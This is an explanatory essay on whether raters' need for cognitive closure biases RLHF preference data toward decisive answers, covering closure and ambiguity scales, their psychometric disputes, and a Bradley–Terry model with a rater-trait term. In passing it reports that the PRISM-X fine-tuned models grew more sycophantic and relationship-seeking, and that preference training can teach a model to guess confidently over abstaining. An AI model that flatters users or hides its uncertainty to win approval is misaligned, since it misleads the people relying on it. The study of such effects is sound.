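# Raters' need for cognitive closure and its effect on AI preference data

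## Pairwise ratings and the need for closure

AI companies train chatbots partly on many thousands of choices people make between pairs of answers. For each choice, a person known as a rater or annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Raters differ in personality, and one difference that could matter is their need for cognitive closure, or need for closure. This is the desire for a definite answer and discomfort when a question stays open. Psychologists have measured it since the 1990s. If it affects which answers raters choose, then how readily a chatbot commits to a conclusion may depend partly on who rated its answers.

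Suppose raters compare two correct answers to the question of which city was the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. The decisive answer is "Harrisburg." The hedged answer is "Most likely Harrisburg, though I'm not completely certain, so check a reliable source if it matters." A rater who wants the matter settled might pick the first and regard the rest of the second as padding. A rater who is at ease with open questions might value the warning, or at least not mind it. But a rater who already knows the capital may pick the first because the hedge is useless to them, whatever their personality, so we can't infer the reason from the choice alone.

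The question comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), who use a starker pair of responses, the decisive but wrong answer "State College" and a refusal to answer. They argue that a user may suspect "State College" is wrong and still prefer it because it is concrete. A model trained on such preferences may then learn that guessing is rewarded more than abstaining. Because a hedged answer still names a city and a refusal does not, people's dislike of refusals is only a rough guide to how they treat hedges.

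### How choices shape a model

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank possible answers. Second, where several raters have judged the same answers, developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority. Third, developers fit a reward model, a second program that can score any answer. Fourth, they adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

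Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common format for pairwise ratings as a scale running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used eight points, which removes the tie and forces a choice. In that work, as in other projects, developers then reduced the rating to a binary signal before training, so a rater who slightly preferred "Harrisburg." counts as much as one who found the hedged answer maddening. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of the values in RLHF datasets, describes records with one column for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. A "chosen" response was rated better than the one alternative on the screen, but it may still be incorrect.

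Single choices are also fairly unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use remembered facts about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small and the task was personalization, not factual questions, but the result suggests that one choice is weak evidence about the rater and that a personality trait would only show up across many choices by the same person.

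The reward model learns from these records by adjusting its scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. It can then score answers nobody has rated, which is both useful and risky. If raters keep preferring short, confident answers to questions like the Pennsylvania one, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for confidence itself, even on questions about chest pain. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly, but the raters' preferences still shape the chatbot.

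There is decent evidence that training on human ratings can teach a model a style of answering as well as content. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot answers rated by 1,500 people, and then invited 530 of those people back to talk to the result. Participants preferred the fine-tuned models to the original. Those models also gave longer answers and showed more sycophancy and relationship-seeking behavior, which participants rewarded in the short run. Decisiveness is a similar trait, so models could plausibly learn it in the same way, although this experiment did not test that.

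AI judges now provide some of the feedback that human raters once gave. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

Lambert notes that professional workforces, following long and detailed instructions, generate the human preference data for the most popular models. This could reduce any effect of personality. Temperament has much less room to affect ratings when the instructions tell raters to reward honest statements of uncertainty, and supervisors check that they do, than when raters only have to say which answer they like better.

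### Closure, ambiguity and the enjoyment of thinking

In *Motivated closing of the mind*, the standard account of the trait, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) define the need for closure as a desire for "definite knowledge on some issue". They call it nonspecific, meaning that any firm answer will do. For example, a patient with a high need for closure mainly wants to know a test result, whereas a patient who hopes for a negative result wants a particular answer.

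In their theory, the need for closure produces two tendencies. Urgency is the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible, which leads people to "seize" on the first adequate answer they meet. Permanence is the inclination to keep closure for as long as possible, which leads people to "freeze" on the answer they have and resist reopening the question. A rater who seizes reads "Harrisburg." and settles on it immediately. Once that rater has frozen, they find the caveats in the other answer irritating and no longer treat them as information.

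Raters with a high need for closure may favor whichever answer they read first, rather than the more decisive one. Suppose the hedged answer, "Most likely Harrisburg," is on the left and the rater reads it first. A rater in a hurry for closure could find it adequate, settle on it, and barely glance at the other. The theory is compatible with either preference, and only an experiment that varies the order of the answers can separate the two.

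Kruglanski and Webster also treat the need for closure as both a lasting trait and a passing state that a situation can bring on, for example through time pressure. A paid rater rushing through the last comparisons of a shift might behave like a person with a high need for closure while scoring low on the questionnaire that measures the trait. A whole pool of raters could therefore lean toward decisive answers even if none of them had an unusual personality. The questionnaire also covers much more than dislike of hedging. *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994), which introduced it, counts close-mindedness and a preference for order and structure among the trait's five aspects.

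Ambiguity tolerance overlaps with the need for closure, but it concerns how comfortable a person is with unclear, complex or conflicting information rather than how much they want an answer. *Ambiguity tolerance in organizations* (2015), a review of the concept, treats it as a stable tendency to react to perceived ambiguity with more or less intensity. The reaction can be attraction as well as aversion. People enjoy a murder mystery, for example, because they do not yet know who did it. Aversion does not always make people hasty. The review points out that anxiety about an ambiguous situation can drive a search for clarity, so an intolerant rater might read both answers more carefully than other raters and welcome the instruction to check a source. Rautu (2018), in *Toward a Structurally-Sound Model of Uncertainty-Related Personality Traits*, lists both traits alongside the related traits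 of intolerance of uncertainty, uncertainty orientation and the personal need for structure.

The subject of the question probably matters too. According to the review, people are generally averse to ambiguity when it could hide real harm, and more curious about it when it couldn't. A rater may therefore react quite differently to a hedge about whether two medicines are safe together, which leaves a possible danger unresolved, than to a harmless hedge about the capital of Pennsylvania. The rater won't necessarily prefer a decisive answer about the medicines, though, because a confident mistake there is much worse than one about a state capital.

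Need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking, is different from need for closure. Someone can love working through a hard problem and still badly want a firm answer at the end. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) include both traits in *Why Bother Me Again?*, a test of how well AI assistants remember the way a user likes to be helped. They expect people high in need for cognition to prefer detailed replies, and people high in need for closure to prefer that the assistant hide its uncertainty. The second expectation is the one at issue here, but it remains an expectation. Neither of the two studies of AI answers that they discuss alongside it measured a trait, and the users in their own test are simulations based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*.

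Caveats make an answer longer, so a rater who dislikes effortful reading and a rater who dislikes open questions may both pick the shorter answer, "Harrisburg." A study that measures only one of these traits could easily attribute the other's effect to it.

### A variable missing from the data

Raters' need for closure can affect preference data without being recorded in it. Suppose, for illustration, that raters high in need for closure choose the decisive answer 80% of the time, and raters low in it 40% of the time. A pool with equal numbers of each chooses the decisive answer 60% of the time, as does a pool of identical people who each choose it 60% of the time. A developer who sees only the totals cannot tell these pools apart and will conclude in both cases that people mildly prefer decisive answers. If the mixed pool instead contains three high-closure raters for every low-closure one,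 the figure rises to 70%, and the developer will conclude that the preference is stronger, even though the recruitment has changed and the public has not.

Published preference datasets differ in what they record about their raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) do not link choices to individual raters. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons, with a median of 67 per rater. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, describes what two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, record about their raters.

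| Dataset | Raters | Background recorded or required | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | Choices not linked to individuals | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Demographics, use of AI, stated preferences, self-described values | Kirk and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Country; subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 189 | Fluent English, education | *Diverging Preferences* |
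| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | Fluent English, based in the US | *Diverging Preferences* |

As of December 2026, no published dataset of pairwise comparisons appears to record its raters' need for closure. If a dataset links choices to individuals, an analyst could check whether some raters consistently favor decisive answers, but could not tell why they do. Companies may hold data on raters' need for closure privately, though there is no sign of it. Lambert observes that no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

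Several projects have come close to measuring the need for closure in people who choose between AI answers. Nahar and colleagues gave 599 people a six-item measure of the trait, but the participants rated answers one at a time. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people designed for simulating them, includes a fifteen-item scale but no choices between AI answers. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) also used the fifteen-item scale, in an experiment on whether talking to a chatbot makes people more willing to help immigrants. *PluriHarms* (2026) recorded annotators' psychological traits, but for ratings of how harmful something is.

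Without such a measure, any effect of the trait would be mistaken for a fact about people in general. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue, demographics and interface design as sources of variation in raters' judgments, but not temperament. It also names "confidence bias", the preference for fluent wrong answers, as a common error in preference data. It recommends fact-checking and expert labels as remedies, but not examining which raters show the bias most.

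Research on rater inconsistency suggests that the makeup of a pool can matter quite a lot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The figure does not transfer to need for closure, because that is a different trait and choosing between a decisive and a hedged answer is a different task from judging harm. The finding does make it harder to assume that individual quirks cancel out.

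### Three questions

Does a rater's need for closure affect which answer they pick? If so, is the effect large enough to change a trained model, and what, if anything, should developers do about it?

To test directly whether the need for closure affects raters' choices, researchers would measure it in each rater, show each rater many pairs of answers that match in content but differ in how firmly they commit to a conclusion, and randomize the order. No published dataset was collected this way, so the evidence has to come from psychology experiments on closure, studies of single AI answers, and research on why annotators disagree.

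Even if the need for closure affects raters' choices, that effect may not reach the model. One reason is that the two answers in a pair may not differ in how firm they are. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained even one answer expressing traditional values. Prompting for diverse answers raised this to 60%. They were studying values, but the same reasoning applies to hedging. If a model hedges by default, both answers in a pair will hedge, and a rater who wants a firm answer can't show that preference by choosing between them. Another reason for caution is that, in the PRISM-X experiment, adapting a model to each person's own ratings brought only marginal gains over training on everyone's ratings together. Stable differences between raters may be small, or the usual handful of ratings per person may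 be too few to capture them.

Whether developers should correct for raters' need for closure depends on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have some authority because they represent the public. If raters supply evidence about which answer is accurate, a preference for firm answers is a source of error, and developers have reason to correct for it. If they represent the public, the case for correction is much less clear, because a public that dislikes hedging is arguably entitled to have that dislike counted. Developers would instead need to correct for a pool of raters who dislike hedging more or less than the public does.

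## What the closure and ambiguity scales measure

Psychologists measure the need for closure with a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves, usually from 1 to 6. Their score is the average. Most of the statements concern daily routine, other people's behavior and the experience of making decisions, and few concern reading an answer to a question. Two raters can therefore get the same high score for different reasons, only some of which would lead a rater to dislike hedged answers.

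### Five facets and one total

Webster and Kruglanski's original Need for Closure Scale, from 1994, has 42 statements, or items. They cover five aspects of the trait, which psychologists call facets. One item from each gives a fair idea of the whole:

- order and structure: "I enjoy having a clear and structured mode of life"
- predictability: "I dislike unpredictable situations"
- discomfort with ambiguity: "I dislike it when a person's statement could mean many different things"
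- decisiveness: "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently"
- closed-mindedness: "I do not usually consult many different opinions before forming my own view"

The decisiveness item comes from Rautu. The others come from Roets and Van Hiel's *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, which reprints the scale in its later, revised form. Sixteen of the original 42 items describe a wish to keep a question open, and agreeing with them lowers the score.

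In *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, Webster and Kruglanski tested whether scores on the scale differed between groups they expected to differ in the trait, and compared the scale with related personality measures. They also checked whether high scorers behave like people in situations that make almost anyone want closure, such as time pressure. According to Rautu, high scorers did show some of the same effects. This last test is the most useful for studying raters, because it connects the questionnaire to how people judge things.

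Self-report is a slightly odd way to measure the need for closure. Kruglanski (2004), in *Motivational Bases of Closed and Open Mindedness*, assumes that this need works outside awareness. On this view, people who settle on an answer early feel they have considered just the right amount of information. Such a rater could honestly report consulting plenty of opinions before deciding, and so score low on closed-mindedness.

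### The 1997 dispute

In *What the Need for Closure Scale Measures and What It Does Not*, Neuberg, Judice and West (1997) argued that the scale mixes several dimensions, so its total score has no clear meaning. They also argued that it duplicates existing questionnaires, especially the Personal Need for Structure scale, which Neuberg and Newsom had published in 1993.

As Roets and Van Hiel describe the critique, the items for order, predictability, ambiguity and closed-mindedness correlated with one another, while the decisiveness items formed a dimension unrelated to the rest. If that is right, someone who likes order but struggles to decide could get the same total score as someone who decides quickly but cares little for order. Neuberg's group suggested that the first dimension was freezing, the tendency to hold on to an answer, and the second was seizing, the tendency to grab one quickly.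 Other researchers disputed that interpretation for years.

Kruglanski, Nadir Atash and colleagues (1997), in *Psychological Theory Testing Versus Psychometric Nay-Saying*, replied that neither point threatened the theory. They argued that the two scales should correlate because both try to measure the same construct. They also denied having claimed that the closure scale had a single dimension, and said that researchers could use the total score to test the theory's predictions even if it had more than one. Neuberg (1997), in *On Dimensionality, Discriminant Validity, and the Role of Psychometric Analyses*, answered that the reply contained no data refuting the critique, and that using the total this way "invites interpretational ambiguity".

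The evidence largely supports the critics. *A cross-cultural study of the need for cognitive closure scale* (Mannetti and Pierro, 2002), which Kruglanski coauthored, found that a model with two broad factors fitted best in Croatia, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. The denial that anyone had claimed a single dimension is also hard to reconcile with the 1994 article, which treats the need for closure as one underlying variable with several manifestations.

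Kruglanski's defense of the total score still has some merit. A score can predict behavior even if it mixes several things. A company that only wanted to know which raters tend to pick decisive answers could use the total if it predicted that. But the company could not learn from the total whether those raters dislike open questions or just like short, tidy answers, and the difference matters if it wants to correct for the preference.

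The need for closure overlaps heavily with the need for structure. Roets and Van Hiel found a correlation of 0.80 between the revised closure scale and Bar-Tal's need for structure questionnaire, which rises to about 0.89 after correcting for measurement error in both. Any "need for closure" effect on ratings could therefore be described almost equally well as a "need for structure" effect. The closure scale's correlation with need for cognition, the enjoyment of thinking, was only −0.29, so the questionnaires do separate that trait from the need for closure.

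*The Need for Closure and the Need for Structure* (1999) reports that neither scale showed sex differences or any relation to age in two samples of undergraduates. Undergraduates don't vary much in age, so the age result is weak evidence about adults in general. Still, a developer who balances a rater pool on age and gender can't assume this also balances the need for closure.

### Separating the need from the ability

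Roets and Van Hiel offered a better explanation of the decisiveness problem in *Separating ability from need* (2007). Making important decisions "quickly and confidently" is a skill, and someone can strongly want closure but be bad at reaching it. A rater who struggles to choose between each pair of answers and hates the indecision would get a low decisiveness score on the original scale, despite having the discomfort the scale was meant to detect.

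They replaced the seven old decisiveness items with six new ones, such as "I would rather make a decision quickly than sleep over it", leaving 41 items in the scale. Unlike the old items, the new ones predicted seizing even after they controlled for ability. Scores on the new items also shifted when they manipulated people's motivation during a task. Kruglanski and several coauthors later called the result the "improved version of the scale", so the two camps more or less agreed on this point.

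This makes older studies that used the original items harder to interpret, because a high total partly reflects confidence in one's own decisions. Confident people might like decisive answers for reasons other than a need for closure, for instance because they trust themselves to spot a wrong one.

The items in the revised scale are still only loosely related. When Roets and Van Hiel pooled answers from 1,584 people, a single common component accounted for 23% of the variation across the 41 items. The total score is reliable because the quirks of individual items largely average out, but people with the same total can still answer the items quite differently.

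The closed-mindedness items fit the rest of the scale especially badly. Four of the eight had loadings between −0.06 and 0.09. A loading measures how closely an item tracks what all the items share, so people's answers to these four were almost unrelated to the rest of the scale. All four are reverse-scored statements about considering other views or seeing several solutions, and reverse-scored items often perform poorly. But most of the reverse-scored items about order and predictability performed reasonably well, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation. People may also be bad judges of their own open-mindedness, as we would expect from Kruglanski's point about awareness.

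### Short forms

Researchers often found the full scale's 41 or 42 items too many and used their own subsets of 8, 14 or 26, usually without saying which items they chose or why. In 2011 Roets and Van Hiel proposed a standard short form, made up of the three items from each facet that had the highest loadings on the common component. Its Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how consistently people answer the items, was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the full scale. When 93 people answered again a month later, their two scores on the short form correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the full scale. That is stable enough to treat the score as a trait, though a rater's score could still drift between recruitment and the end of a long project.

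The short form correlated at 0.95 with the full scale, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers calculated the short score from fifteen of the answers people gave on the full scale. Roets and Van Hiel acknowledge that people might answer differently when they see the fifteen items on their own. The short form is quick enough to use with raters. Millisecond's *Need For Closure Scale (NFCS)*, a computerized version, takes about a minute.

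The short form's content is a bigger problem for AI research than its length. Its six items on order and predictability, which ask about routines, structured living and unpredictable people, have the highest or near-highest loadings. A rater who completely agrees with all six and slightly disagrees (3 out of 6) with the other nine would average 4.2, well above the sample's average of 3.76, even though those answers show no particular discomfort with open questions.

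Only two or three of the short scale's fifteen items come close to describing a reaction to a hedged answer. One is "I dislike questions which could be answered in many different ways." Another is about statements with many possible meanings, although a good hedge doesn't really have that fault. "Most likely Harrisburg" clearly means that the speaker thinks it is Harrisburg but isn't sure. The item that seems closest, about how annoying it is to listen to people who can't make up their minds, is in the full scale but was left out of the short one. A study of AI raters would benefit from adding it back.

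Roets and Van Hiel advise against scoring the short form's three-item facets separately, because they chose the items to represent the trait as a whole. Staszak, Maciejowska and colleagues (2022), in *The Relationship between the Need for Closure and Coronavirus Fear*, did score them separately, in a sample of 380 Polish adults. Alpha was between 0.75 and 0.78 for order, predictability and decisiveness, but only 0.56 for ambiguity and 0.59 for closed-mindedness. Taken at face value, these last two alphas mean that over 40% of the variation in each score was measurement error, which would tend to make any real link with ratings look weaker than it is.

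Staszak and colleagues point out that alpha can underestimate the reliability of very short scales, and that their figures resemble earlier ones, including those for the Polish short form. Kossowska, Hanusz and Trejtowicz developed that form with data from 1,754 people in *Skrócona wersja Skali Potrzeby Poznawczego Domknięcia*. Both points are fair, but similar figures in another sample only suggest that the weakness persists. Unfortunately, ambiguity and closed-mindedness also seem to be the facets most relevant to hedging.

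Pierro and Kruglanski's questionnaire drops the five facets and tries to measure urgency and permanence directly, with seven items each. A study of raters needs separate scores for the two, but they have been hard to measure consistently. Silva-Alegria (2025), in *Psychometric Properties Of The Need For Cognitive Closure Scale*, gave the fourteen items to 328 people in Lima and found that neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model fitted acceptably. Cutting the test to eight items produced an acceptable fit, with reliabilities of 0.67 for urgency and 0.60 for permanence. The two scores then correlated at only 0.15, compared with 0.67 for the full test in an earlier Spanish sample.

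Jaume, Schetsche and colleagues (2022) surveyed 690 university students in Argentina for *Factor Structure and Internal Consistency on a Reduced Version* and also kept eight items, though a different eight. Their reliabilities were 0.76 and 0.64. The labels also need care, because some items don't seem to fit them. One urgency item in the Peruvian version is about choosing "quickly and without hesitation", which sounds like the ability that Roets and Van Hiel had worked to remove. One of its permanence items is about discomfort at not finding a quick answer, which sounds like urgency.

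*A general survey measure of the need for closure* describes an even shorter, five-item version for population surveys. It was adapted from the work on the fifteen-item form and validated in three studies, after an earlier five-item attempt failed. A measure like this could help a developer compare a rater pool with the public. The six-item measure that Nahar and colleagues used is nearly as short.

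### Ambiguity tolerance and its overlap with closure

Work on ambiguity tolerance began much earlier. Rautu traces it to Frenkel-Brunswik, who reported in 1949 that children with extremely strong ethnic prejudice sorted people into strict categories such as good and bad. When these children looked at ambiguous images, they also made up their minds too early and were slow to change them as conflicting information came in. Frenkel-Brunswik took both habits to be signs of one underlying trait, but later researchers found that the results of different tests for it did not agree well.

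In 1962 Budner redefined tolerance of ambiguity as a range from seeing ambiguous situations as threatening to seeing them as desirable, and published a sixteen-item questionnaire to measure it. For Budner, a situation can be ambiguous because it is unfamiliar, too complex or contains conflicting cues. An AI answer that lays out three competing explanations for a war is ambiguous in at least two of these ways, but a brief hedge such as "Most likely Harrisburg" is hardly ambiguous in any of them. A person could therefore have little tolerance for ambiguity in Budner's sense and still not mind such hedges.

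Many more questionnaires followed. In 2015 Lauriola and colleagues pooled 133 items from seven of them and found three factors: discomfort with ambiguity, a tendency to see people and moral questions in absolute terms, and a liking for complexity and novelty. They then built a thirty-item questionnaire around these factors, the Multidimensional Attitude Toward Ambiguity Scale.

Rautu tested how much these measures differ by comparing the revised closure scale and Lauriola's ambiguity scale with two others: a measure of intolerance of uncertainty, which clinicians had devised to explain excessive worry, and a measure of how people cope with uncertainty. The analysis used answers from 680 Americans and 360 Italian students, although the Italians had filled in the original closure scale rather than the revised one. For each questionnaire, Rautu estimated what all its items have in common, apart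 from its facets and measurement error, and then correlated these common factors.

In the American data, nearly all the correlations were above 0.90, and many were indistinguishable from 1. In the Italian data, most were between 0.70 and 0.90. The difference may partly come from how the surveys ordered the items. The American survey mixed items from different questionnaires, while the Italian one kept each questionnaire intact, which Rautu thinks probably inflated agreement among items from the same questionnaire. The comparison left out decisiveness because the two surveys used different versions of it.

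Need for closure and ambiguity tolerance are different concepts, but the questionnaires barely distinguish them, at least among Americans. This makes findings about one trait more relevant to the other.

Rautu argues that four narrower traits describe people better than any of the scales' total scores. Uncertainty distress is anxiety and paralysis when facing the unknown. Preference for structure covers planning, routine and gathering information. Preference for novelty and complexity is close to curiosity. Categorical thinking is the belief that questions have one right answer. In two further studies, these four traits were better than the existing scales at predicting how people gather evidence and avoid ambiguous material.

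If Rautu is right, the total score could be a poor predictor of how raters treat hedges, because its parts may have opposite effects. Preference for structure correlated at 0.70 with a deliberate style of decision-making, which involves collecting evidence and weighing the options carefully. Raters who decide this way might welcome a caveat. Categorical thinking seems more likely to make people dislike hedging, and of all the factors it correlated most strongly with feeling certain about one's decisions. However, it also replicated least cleanly across the three samples.

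### Comparing raters from different countries

Companies recruit raters in many countries, so a score of 4.2 on the closure scale should mean roughly the same thing in each. By 2004, according to Kruglanski, the scale existed in eleven other languages, including Hebrew, Korean and Spanish. But translation alone doesn't guarantee comparable scores.

Kossowska, Van Hiel and colleagues (2002), in *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale*, examined this in samples of 340 Poles, 623 Flemish Belgians, 429 Koreans and 240 Americans. The items grouped in the same way in all four samples, again under two broad factors. The researchers then tested two stricter conditions. Metric invariance means that a given difference in the trait changes people's answers by the same amount in every country. Scalar invariance means that people with equal levels of the trait give the same answers on average in every country.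 Without scalar invariance, a difference between national averages could come from the translation alone. Both conditions held for some of the scale but not all of it. Kossowska and colleagues concluded that comparing countries is meaningful.

The Americans and Koreans had higher average scores than the Flemish, and the Poles scored lowest, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between East and West. These differences suggest that moving a rating project from Warsaw to Seoul could unintentionally change the pool's average need for closure. The samples are more than two decades old, though, and the researchers used the original scale with its flawed decisiveness items. The trouble with the fourteen-item test in Peru is another reason to check a questionnaire in each new country before comparing scores.

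Norms of politeness could also affect ratings. Kruglanski cites a sociologist's observation that in traditional Javanese culture, open and direct communication seems rude. A rater from such a background might want a firm answer but still mark down a blunt one.

### Predictions for each facet

The table below gives a prediction for each facet of the revised scale. These predictions are guesses based on the wording of the items, and no study has tested them with pairs of AI answers. Only decisiveness and closed-mindedness fairly directly suggest a preference for decisive answers. Raters who score high on the other three facets could like a hedged answer just as much if it is well organized and clearly worded.

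| Facet | Prediction: what a high-scoring rater would favor | What could mislead a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Order and structure | Headings, numbered steps and a tidy layout | The tidier answer may also be the more decisive one |
| Predictability | A familiar format and a clear account of what to expect | A caveat about what might go wrong can make events more predictable |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | Wording with only one possible meaning | "About 70% likely" is uncertain but perfectly clear |
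| Decisiveness (revised items) | A conclusion in the first sentence and little to read after it | Impatient raters may choose any shorter answer, hedged or not |
| Closed-mindedness | A single viewpoint, especially one the rater already holds | A hedged answer that agrees with the rater may beat a decisive one that doesn't |

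## How a rater trait would enter a reward model

A rater's need for closure can affect a reward model only through the answers the rater picks. The usual reward model gives each answer a single score, regardless of who the rater is, and treats every choice as noisy evidence about those scores. Adding one term for the trait gives a formula that helps to distinguish the ways personality could matter from the ways it can't.

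### Adding a trait to the Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and only the gap between the two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 0.5 gives it 62%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A's lead equals the natural logarithm of its odds of winning, called the log odds or logit.

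Developers fit the scores by minimizing a loss, which for each choice is log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))), where r is an answer's score (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so scoring a pair in the wrong order raises the loss a lot.

To bring in need for closure, we can split the score into quality and decisiveness, and let the weight on decisiveness vary with the rater:

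logit P(A beats B for rater i) = q(A) − q(B) + (a + g·z_i)·(d(A) − d(B))

- q is an answer's quality, meaning everything raters value in it apart from decisiveness, such as accuracy and clarity.
- d is its decisiveness, on a scale where "Harrisburg." might be 1 unit above "Most likely Harrisburg, though I'm not completely certain."
- z_i is rater i's standardized need for closure. An average person scores 0, and someone one standard deviation above average scores +1.
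- a is the weight an average rater gives to decisiveness. It is negative if the average rater prefers hedging.
- g is the trait-by-feature interaction, or how much that weight changes with each standard deviation of need for closure.

If g is zero, raters high and low in need for closure give decisiveness the same weight. The formula is a simplification because it makes the trait's effect linear and represents an answer's decisiveness with a single number.

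### General harshness cancels out

Suppose the only effect of a high need for closure is that raters mark every AI answer down. If rater i's harshness is h_i, that rater values A at r(A) − h_i and B at r(B) − h_i. The difference is r(A) − r(B), so the harshness cancels out. The same happens if the trait makes people lenient.

Thurstone, the psychologist who developed the method of paired comparisons in the 1920s, had noticed something similar with handwriting. A judge in a generous mood sees both samples as slightly better than usual. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, showed algebraically that the effect of mood cancels out in the comparison, however moods vary across judges. A judge's particular taste for one of the objects, which Andrich treated separately, does not cancel and is g in the formula above.

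So if high-closure participants in a study rate AI answers one at a time and give lower ratings to everything, we can't infer which answer they would pick from a pair. For that, we need to know whether the gap between their ratings of decisive and hedged answers is larger than other people's.

Harshness can affect the data again when developers build pairs from separate ratings. Lambert describes a method that pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Harshness still mostly cancels if one person rated both answers, but if different people rated them, an answer may lose only because its rater was harsh. This adds only noise when answers are assigned to raters at random, but a harsh group that mostly rated one model's answers would bias the data against that model.

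The weight that all raters share, a, is harder to detect than g. Pollitt and Elliott (2003), in *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, describe the same problem among examiners comparing pairs of exam scripts. If every examiner is equally biased against bad handwriting, the analysis can't detect the bias, because neat handwriting effectively becomes part of what makes a script good. If only some examiners are biased, their choices consistently differ from the common ranking. In preference data, a liking for decisive answers that all raters share likewise looks like quality, but differences between raters are visible in any dataset that links choices to individuals.

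Need for closure might also affect how carefully raters read, and the formula doesn't account for this. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) discusses models that multiply the gap between two scores by a number for the rater's competence. A less careful rater has a smaller multiplier, so their choices are closer to 50–50. If the multiplier applies to the whole gap, it weakens preferences but never reverses them.

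The problem is worse if hurried raters overlook quality but still notice decisiveness. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a habitual preference, such as one for concise answers, can fit Bradley–Terry scores perfectly and still reverse the ranking that people would reach after careful thought. Suppose a hedged answer is better by 0.6 in quality, a decisive one is better by 1 unit in decisiveness, and every rater gives decisiveness a weight of 0.5. A careful rater picks the decisive answer 48% of the time, while a rater who notices only half the quality difference picks it 55% of the time. Researchers could easily mistake this difference in attention for a difference in taste. Pairs matched for quality avoid the problem because they have no quality difference to overlook.

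### A worked example

For illustration, suppose two answers have equal quality but differ by 1 in decisiveness, and g is 0.2. The table shows how often the more decisive answer wins when the average rater clearly prefers decisiveness (a = 0.5) and when the average rater barely cares about it (a = 0.05).

| Average weight, a | Need for closure, z | Log odds | Decisive answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
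| 0.5 | One rater at −1 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 0.5 | One rater at +1 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 0.5 | Pool with mean 0 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 0.5 | Pool with mean +0.5 | 0.60 | 65% |
| 0.05 | Pool with mean −0.5 | −0.05 | 49% |
| 0.05 | Pool with mean +0.5 | 0.15 | 54% |

The rows for pools are calculated as if every rater had the mean score. Allowing for a normal spread around the mean changes the results by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

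When a is 0.5, the two individual raters differ by ten percentage points. But moving the whole pool up by half a standard deviation on the trait, a big change in recruitment, raises the decisive answer's win rate by less than three points. The decisive answer wins in either pool, so a developer would draw nearly the same conclusion from both.

When a is 0.05, moving the pool's mean from −0.5 to +0.5 changes which answer wins. Need for closure therefore matters most when the average rater is nearly indifferent, and much less when one answer is clearly better. If the hedged answer leads by 2 in quality and a is 0.5, the decisive answer wins 15% of the time with a rater at −1 and 21% with a rater at +1.

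### What the reward model learns without seeing the trait

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one of its examples, so a rater's need for closure qualifies too. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a measure taken from an old voting rule. This is an answer's average chance of beating the other candidate answers, across all the raters in the pool. For example, if "Harrisburg." beats the hedged answer 62% of the time and a refusal 90% of the time, its Borda count is 76%.

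Halpern and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores rank answers in the same order as their actual average win rates. With these scores, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

In the worked example, a reward model trained on the pool that prefers the decisive answer 65% of the time learns a reward gap of about 0.6 between that answer and the alternative. The whole gap appears in the model as a difference between the answers, although 0.1 of it came from recruiting people with a higher need for closure.

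The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models have limited data and apply what they learn from one prompt to others, so the theorem is only a rough guide to what they do.

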